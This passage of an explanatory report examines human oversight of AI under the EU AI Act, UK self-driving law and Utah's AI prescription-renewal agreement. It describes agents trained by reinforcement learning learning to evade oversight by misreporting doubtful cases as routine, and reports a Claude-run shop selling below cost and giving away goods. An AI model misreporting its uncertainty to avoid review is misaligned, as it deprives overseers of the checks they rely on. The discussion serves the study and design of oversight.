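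The bank's service assesses creditworthiness and profiles the applicant, so it is high-risk under the AI Act and cannot be exempt, whatever the officer does. The software company must give the officer a way to interpret the draft and reverse it. A display that listed the phone bill and its address would have helped much more than a score alone. The bank must choose an officer with the competence, authority and support to disagree, and must tell the nurse that it used the system. Banks can meet the Act's monitoring duty by complying with financial governance law, but they must still assign a suitable overseer.

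All of this assumes the service is new. If the software company first sold the same model in the EU in early 2027 and has not significantly changed it since, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to the nurse's refusal, and the nurse would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Whether overseers correct the system

Both laws assume that a capable person with real authority will often notice when the machine is wrong. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested a version of this assumption in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system, which discriminated, or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

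The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected those choices. In later interviews and workshops, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

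Discrimination is especially hard for an individual reviewer to find. One rejected woman may look like any other weak applicant, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of files. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence about errors visible in a single file, such as the nurse's phone bill.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) examined accuracy as well as bias. Online workers used a risk score to help them predict whether criminal defendants would break the conditions of pretrial release and whether borrowers would repay their loans. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. The workers were not trained loan officers and no real loans were at stake,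 but the task closely resembled what Article 14 expects of an overseer.

A more encouraging result comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff deciding which reports to investigate were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault. Unlike the loan officer who sees only a number and a draft refusal, they had the caller's account and other records, so they could form a view without the score.

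### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official keep discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green interprets the evidence as showing that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

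The policies then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when the official misses them, the official takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor. Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it through a democratic process.

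The best reply to Green's criticism is that it applies mainly to oversight used in place of other safeguards. The AI Act requires oversight in addition to risk management, data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. Under the draft guidelines, adding a reviewer does not make a high-risk system a low-risk one, so providers cannot make the bargain that Green fears. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, sets out another argument for oversight, that it assigns responsibility to identifiable people. Without an overseer, there would also be nobody at the bank to hear about the phone bill.

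This answers the charge that oversight inevitably legitimises bad systems, but not Green's objection about evidence. The Digital Omnibus notes that, of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require assessment by outside bodies. Providers of other systems check their own compliance. Before a bank first uses an AI system to assess people's creditworthiness, it must describe its oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment, but the Act does not expressly require a trial showing that its loan officers catch the system's errors. Regulators could largely meet Green's objection by asking for such a trial. They could, for instance, plant known mistakes among real cases and count how many the officers find.

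### Agents that act in long chains

A loan decision has one obvious point at which a person can review it, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal, none of which has to look like a decision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved. They find its oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

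Their opening example is a small office shop that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. In a later version at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An overseer who approved each discount separately could have found most of them reasonable even as the shop lost money. The shop would also not be high-risk under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems but many fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 would not apply to them.

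*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections, all of which falls under Annex III. If such an agent handled 600 applications in ten minutes, a person who spent two minutes checking each one would need 20 hours. If the agent also sent the emails, pressing a stop button after fifteen minutes would be too late, because every rejection would already have gone out. Having a person approve every email in advance would cause approval fatigue, which a later section examines through an experiment with dangerous computer commands.

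Nannini and colleagues raise a further problem, which earlier automation did not have. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and this may teach an agent to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for filling vacancies quickly could learn, without any wish to deceive, to describe doubtful cases as routine because referring them to a person slows it down. An instruction to "ask when unsure" would then be less reliable, because training would have distorted how the agent reports doubt.

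This is a reason to build oversight as an external constraint. For security, Nannini and colleagues look to limits on an agent's privileges that are enforced outside the generative model, and the same reasoning applies to review. The recruiter's agent could draft rejections but have no credentials for sending them. A separate mail system would hold the drafts until a recruiter released them in batches, after reading a random sample and comparing rejection rates for men and women. The agent could not bypass this step by misjudging or misdescribing a case. Article 14 allows for such a design because it accepts both measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the deployer puts in place.

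An external constraint can stop an agent from sending an email, but it cannot be used to check whether the ranking behind the email was fair. Someone still has to decide which actions to hold for review and what the reviewer should look for. Nannini and colleagues recommend that the provider start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so for some agents even a complete list will not be enough.

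## British law on vehicles that drive without a person watching

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person can oversee a high-risk system, whereas the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses when a vehicle may drive with nobody watching it. The UK Act became law in May 2024 and covers Great Britain, but much of it is not yet in force.

### What counts as driving autonomously

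A vehicle travels "autonomously" under the Act if its own equipment controls its motion and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The second condition excludes a car whose software does all the steering while someone sits with their hands near the wheel, or while a technician watches by video link, ready to brake.

To gain permission, a vehicle must satisfy the "self-driving test". It must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The test accepts some risk of both crashes and traffic infractions, since "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of an infraction. An infraction is roughly anything that would be an offence or earn a penalty charge if a person were driving.

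The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test to particular places and circumstances. The same car might pass for dry motorways but fail for a town centre at night. An authorisation must name the feature, how to switch it on and off, whether it needs a person in the driving seat, and where and when it meets the test. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), government guidance for local authorities, gives examples of possible limits, such as a list of streets or "not in snow".

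Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would also be tied to a setting, but their proposal includes no checks after a certificate is issued. Under British law, the transport secretary can suspend an authorisation without the company's agreement after a single traffic infraction, or on suspicion while an enquiry continues.

### Who answers for the vehicle

The Act divides a driver's responsibilities among several parties. Passengers in a driverless taxi have none for how it drives.

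| Role | Who is likely to hold it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle's manufacturer or the developer of its software | Keeping the vehicle up to the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | The person in the driving seat | Being fit to drive and taking over when asked |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company running a driverless fleet | Detecting and responding to problems during journeys |
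| Passenger permit holder | A taxi or bus service | Meeting the permit's terms, such as those on accessibility and safeguarding |

One company may hold several of these roles. The self-driving entity and the operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A journey with nobody in a position to control the vehicle needs both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. Using a vehicle this way on the road is an offence if either is missing, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the offence causes a death.

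If a vehicle commits an infraction, the transport secretary can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar ones, fine it, or make it compensate other road users for loss, damage, "inconvenience or annoyance". The entity is exempt if the infraction was wholly the fault of an operator that broke its licensing rules. Companies and their managers also risk fines or prison sentences for withholding or falsifying safety information. The maximum sentence is 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of an incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

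Crash victims can claim compensation separately under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself.

### A motorway journey

In this invented example, a surveyor drives from Swindon to London in a car with a self-driving feature authorised for motorways in dry weather.

A woman joins the M4 at 7:40. While she is driving, she is liable like any other driver. At 7:45 she switches on the car's self-driving feature. She becomes the user-in-charge, because the car is driving but she is still in the driving seat and could take control. Under Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (UK Parliament, 2024), she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. When the car misses a temporary sign at 7:58 and does 70 mph in a 50 mph zone, the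 self-driving entity is responsible.

At 8:10 the car detects heavy rain ahead, which its authorisation does not cover. It issues a **transition demand**, a request that the user-in-charge take control within a set period, here 30 seconds. The rules for such a car must aim to ensure that the surveyor can perceive the demand, even if she has a disability, and that she has enough time to prepare and take over. The Act sets no minimum period. Until the 30 seconds end, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and she keeps her immunity.

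If she takes the wheel after 12 seconds, she becomes the driver again and is responsible for what she does next, but not for a danger that arose before she took over. So if the car had already drifted too close to a lorry and they collide a second after the handover, she is not liable, provided that she drove carefully and competently in that second.

If she has fallen asleep, the car must alert her again after 30 seconds and deal safely with her failure to respond, perhaps by stopping on the hard shoulder. Her immunity ends for anything that happens after the 30 seconds, unless the offence results from the car's failure to handle the situation safely, such as stopping dead in the middle lane. Losing immunity does not make her guilty, because a prosecutor must still prove an offence, and the law does not treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not cause it.

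To use the immunity in court, a defendant has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence would probably be the car's records, so her defence could depend on data held by the company that would be blamed if she were not.

The user's immunity covers only the way the car is driven. She can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, by failing to pay a toll, or by switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that the feature works outside its permitted area. She keeps it if the transport secretary has suspended the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known.

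A transition demand is a form of escalation, and it has the weakness that Bainbridge found in industrial control rooms. The surveyor has not been watching the road, and she has to take over just as conditions get worse. The Act sensibly requires the car to cope if she does not respond. It does less for a driver who responds promptly but badly, because she becomes liable for her own mistakes as soon as she takes control. Much depends on the length of the transition period, and the government has left the safety of handovers to rules it has yet to make.

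### How the SAE levels differ

The best-known classification of automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its levels run from 0, with no sustained automation, to 5, where a vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe state if nobody takes over.

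These levels describe what a manufacturer designed a feature to do, not what the law allows. A manufacturer can build a level 4 car, but the car is not allowed to run without a driver on British roads until the government approves it. The levels also don't specify where a feature works, so one level 4 car might be able to drive itself on six streets and another across a whole city.

The Act's categories do not match the levels exactly. A feature that issues transition demands resembles level 3 because it relies on a person to respond. But the car must also deal safely with a lack of response, which is closer to level 4. The legal category matters more to the surveyor because it determines whether she may stop watching the road.

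### Where the law stands in late 2026

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. The government published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation's closing date was 9 September, according to a July summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Much of the framework still depends on further regulations, and the government aims to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

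Until then, companies can apply to run small driverless pilots. The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, and applications opened a week later. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a driverless taxi needs three approvals: an exemption from certain vehicle regulations, a listing under the 2018 Act as capable of driving itself safely, and a passenger permit. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether the car can drive itself, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles the permit.

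In England, a taxi-like service also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which has six weeks to answer. A refusal with written reasons ends the application. If the authority does not answer, or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented. This prevents an authority from blocking a service by doing nothing, but an overworked authority can also approve a service it has not examined.

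In London, the authority is Transport for London (TfL). *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October by the London Assembly Transport Committee, notes that TfL had promised guidance on how it will decide but had given no date. The committee wants the government to give TfL the power to grant permits. It also reports that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless passenger services, while Europe had none.

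On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in 12 cars driven by software, each with a human driver in the front seat (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

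Wayve called this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but under the Act the cars do not travel autonomously, because a driver monitors them. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a vehicle as "autonomous", "driverless" or "self-driving" in marketing to British consumers unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. The rule should help keep drivers from thinking they can stop watching the road when they can't.

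### Evidence that a vehicle is safe enough

The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer overall. The careful and competent standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft statement adopts the careful and competent standard as the minimum and sets out ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

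Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, that requiring one would delay the expected benefits, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because the pilots will be too small to show whether vehicles had met it. For example, if human drivers had one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles without such a crash to give reasonable confidence that it was no worse. Twelve cars each covering 40,000 miles a year would take about 31 years to drive that far.

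The best evidence comes from the United States, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. *Automated vehicles* cites a peer-reviewed study by Waymo of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. The study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The study estimated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. Separate research on insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

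It would be hard to explain all of these large differences by flaws in the comparison. But Waymo supplied the data for both studies, and the results apply only to its cars. They are also weak evidence about deaths, because Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

The results fit the Act's second aim better than its first, because the benchmark includes bad drivers. Under the tenth draft principle, comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Waymo study meets neither condition. The London Assembly Transport Committee also doubts that results from American cities will apply to London's complex road network. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there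 and who questioned the operators' safety claims.

The government therefore plans to judge vehicles mainly by how they behave. The two agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and companies can submit evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Pilot operators must give notice of reportable incidents, such as collisions, within 24 hours of learning of them. Once authorisations begin, the transport secretary must publish an annual report on the vehicles' performance. A driving test is unlikely to reveal what happens when hundreds of cars meet the same rare problem at once.

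### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo published its explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut also caused a surge in these requests, and staff fell behind. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they worsened the congestion.

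The human check was therefore part of the cause. Each request was reasonable alone, but the power cut triggered many at once. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If requests rise from 10 a minute to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. This problem differs from approval fatigue because it can occur even when staff are fully attentive.

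One car can usually stop safely on a quiet street to wait for an answer. At a busy junction it can block an ambulance, and a fleet of waiting cars can block many junctions at once.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that it would adapt them to its current scale. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This approach is a less formal version of the staged removal of review in Utah's agreement on prescription renewals. Whether it is safe depends on how often the staff's answers changed what a car did. If staff almost always agreed with the car, the checks added delay and little safety. The total of 7,000 crossings doesn't show whether they did, because it combines crossings that staff confirmed with those the cars made alone.

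A British driverless taxi could probably use similar checks and still count as travelling autonomously, because a person who answers occasional questions is not monitoring the car with a view to immediate intervention. Under the pilot rules, remote staff may only advise the driving system. Operators must also plan how much support their cars will need, test their communications, and have a fallback if those fail. The San Francisco case suggests a more demanding test, in which an operator simulates a citywide power cut with its whole fleet on the road and measures how long the cars wait.

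## Utah's agreement on prescription renewals by AI

Utah signed a contract with Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions, rather than writing general rules first, as Britain is doing for driverless vehicles. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic for 12 months, and in return the company accepted limits, reviews and reporting duties. A doctor approves every renewal at first, and the AI system then gains autonomy in stages.

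The legal basis for the agreement is the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). The Act allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign a **regulatory mitigation agreement**, which lets a company use AI despite a state rule that might prevent it. The agency responsible for the rule must also sign. In this case, that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. Each agreement must specify its scope, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting requirements, and the Office must audit the company regularly while the agreement is in force.

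### What each side undertakes

The three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the signed version still has "draft" in its title. The state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, so many accounts date it to January.

| Party | Undertaking | Condition or limit |
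|---|---|---|
| Division of Professional Licensing | Takes no action against Doctronic for letting its AI system authorise renewals | Doctronic keeps to the agreement |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Takes no action against a Doctronic doctor for being the named prescriber | The doctor does nothing else in the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient |
| Doctronic | Renews only listed drugs and follows the agreed checks, escalation rules and phases | The Office can approve changes in writing |
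| Doctronic | Reports monthly on renewals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the system | The Office can ask for more |
| Doctronic | Reports any harm from a renewal | Covers only harm that it becomes aware of |
| Doctronic | Does not sell patients' data or use it for advertising | Applies even to anonymised data |
| Doctronic | Covers the state's losses from claims about the service | Applies to all work that the agreement permits |

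Patients can still sue, and privacy law and federal law still apply. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents as a guarantee of accountability, adding that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the agreement, the Division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is merely named on a renewal. Once doctors stop approving each renewal in advance, the Division would not discipline the named doctor for letting their name be used, though a patient could still sue that doctor.

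The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason, and Doctronic loses its protection as soon as notice arrives. If Doctronic fails in a duty, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem. An inadequate plan voids the agreement, and the Division can then enforce its rules as usual. A change in the law can also end the agreement. The Office therefore has a great deal of power over Doctronic, but ending the agreement would not recall a 90-day supply of pills a pharmacy had already dispensed.

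### From the patient's request to the pharmacy

Suppose a retired miner in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and his prescription has run out.

1. He asks for a renewal on Doctronic's website. The company must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. He has to acknowledge this before he continues.
2. He creates a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity.
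3. He uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks his name and reads the drug and dose. If it can't, it turns him away with an email address for technical support.
4. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If his doctor has since doubled the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
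5. The system asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
6. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his chosen pharmacy. In the first phase, a doctor must approve it before it goes out.
7. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

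The system cannot write a new prescription or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs that the system can renew, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. A patient can renew each drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by video. The agreement does not specify this limit but refers to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

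The miner can ask for a doctor at any point. The system must also escalate his case if the information conflicts, if his condition suggests a complication, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. An exact rule is easy to write for a mismatched dose but much harder to write for complexity. The agreement does not state the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the system escalates cases when it should.

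### The three phases

In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

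In phase two, doctors review renewals afterward instead of approving them in advance. The agreement sets no deadline for that review. If a doctor checks the miner's renewal the next morning, a phone call will probably prevent any harm, but a review three weeks later might be too late.

Under the signed agreement, phase one covered 250 patients in total, whatever they took, though some press reports said it covered 250 renewals in each class of drug. The Office later changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions from that group. The Office must still approve the move.

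The new rule is much better because, under the old one, doctors' reviews of 250 blood pressure prescriptions could have ended prior approval for blood thinners too, even if no doctor had yet reviewed a blood thinner prescription. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if the rule's groups match those classes, ending prior approval for the whole list would require reviews of 2,250 prescriptions. But one group can still contain very different drugs. The class for preventing blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, a prescription blood thinner for which the Office has since proposed much stricter checks.

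The agreement requires Doctronic to measure the system's performance but sets no pass mark on any measure, so the Office has to decide what is good enough. Phase one covers how many requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

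Utah's newer agreements on diagnosis and treatment are stricter. Under one that covers mild acne, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first, according to the Office. The company can apply for lighter review only after reaching at least 95 per cent agreement over hundreds of cases, without missing any condition that should have stopped the system. A severe adverse event returns the service to full human review. Doctronic's agreement as signed has no such automatic return.

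The agreement also does not require Doctronic to repeat a phase after an update, although the company plans to update the system regularly and train it on clinical outcomes. A new version could therefore gain autonomy based on an earlier version's record. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal after such an update. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns that once an organisation has adopted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

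### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small but does not give its size. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests.

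Accounts of the results say that doctors agreed with either 91 or 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, and both figures are correct. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed in 91 per cent of cases. In the other 9 per cent, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, quotes the 97 per cent figure.

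At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would accept 655 of these and question the other 65. The second doctor would accept 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor would approve without more information. Doctors would agree with 193 of the 280 escalations (69 per cent) and find the other 87 (31 per cent) too cautious.

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, and questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 596 of the 720, or 83 per cent. The choice of measure could decide whether a system advances. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, Doctronic would pass on the published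 97 per cent figure but fail on the 91 per cent that the first doctors accepted.

A disagreement does not prove the system was wrong, because doctors also disagree with each other. The Office reports in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a hospital took the miner off lisinopril last week because of his kidneys and he doesn't mention it, pharmacy records may still show the prescription as active. The system and both doctors could then all approve the renewal.

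The Office welcomed the unnecessary escalations as suitable caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would save some patients an appointment, but the system would then differ somewhat from the one the doctors had checked.

### Why a clean record says little about rare harms

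About three months after the launch, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and its doctors disagreed and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

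A few hundred renewals without harm are weak evidence about rare harms. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, and the cases are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is about 3 divided by *n*.

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a record this clean if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
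|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 84 | 97.5% |
| 1,250 | 1 in 418 | 88% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

The second row corresponds to the original phases one and two combined, if each patient renewed one drug once. Even after both phases, the Office could not have ruled out serious harm in 1 renewal in 500. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handled 200,000 renewals a year would seriously harm about 20 people. In phase three, doctors would probably review only one or two of those 20 renewals.

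The evidence from phase one is weaker than it looks in the table. Every renewal needed a doctor's approval, so a clean record shows how safe the system is with doctors checking it, but little about how safe it is alone. Some harm also takes months to appear, and a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a renewal or tell Doctronic. The Office can learn more from near misses, such as the 22 renewals in 1,000 that neither doctor would approve without more information. If it found out what information was missing in those cases, it could estimate how many patients the system would have harmed on its own.

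### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the programme be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The signatories argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

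The Office and the Division refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board's members had acted outside a public meeting.

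The reply defends phase one well, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when patients will receive drugs before any doctor has looked at the renewal. The state said the system must prove safe before those phases begin, but the pass marks for judging this are missing. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

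The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board. It has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals, so the board may have more influence over future agreements than it had over this one.

### The memorandum on health records

Critics also objected that the system does not need to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that the miner collected his pills in March, but not his blood pressure, his kidney tests or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In May, the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three options:

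- Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but the patient can decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing changes.

The Office recommended the middle option. It argued that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue, sometimes without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity without asking a doctor. A strict requirement could also exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate.

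The comparison with ordinary practice is a fair reply to the board, whose letter describes how renewals should work rather than how they often do. The Office's other arguments are less convincing. People without a regular doctor could meet the strict requirement by accepting the free appointment, so it would exclude far fewer than 22 per cent. The Office also cited the doctors' review of every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but that review ends with phase one.

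Finally, it argued that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant, according to the memorandum. The memorandum also proposes requiring laboratory results for several other listed drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it recommends questions about bleeding before every renewal, up-to-date laboratory results, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. It would also ban automatic renewal of short courses of steroids. The Office has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a painkiller ingredient).

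The memorandum also describes a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, since the agreement was supposed to leave patients' legal remedies intact. The Office's slides for the board list changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

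Even with better terms, an injured patient's claim would raise an unsettled legal question. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether a company behind such a system is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI system.

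### The current phase and the federal position

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the programme, and the Office had started an independent review of its data. The agreement's 12 months began when the parties signed it, more than two months before the state announced the service, and ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while state law now permits two. The Office describes any continuation as its own decision, not an automatic renewal. Without an extension, the Division can again enforce its rules against the company.

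Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The agency is not a party to the agreement, so it could change its position without breaking any promise to Doctronic.

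## Replacing approval prompts with an automated check in a coding service

Utah requires a doctor to approve every renewal until the AI system has built up a record. Anthropic removed most approvals from its coding service for a different reason: many users seemed to have stopped reading the requests.

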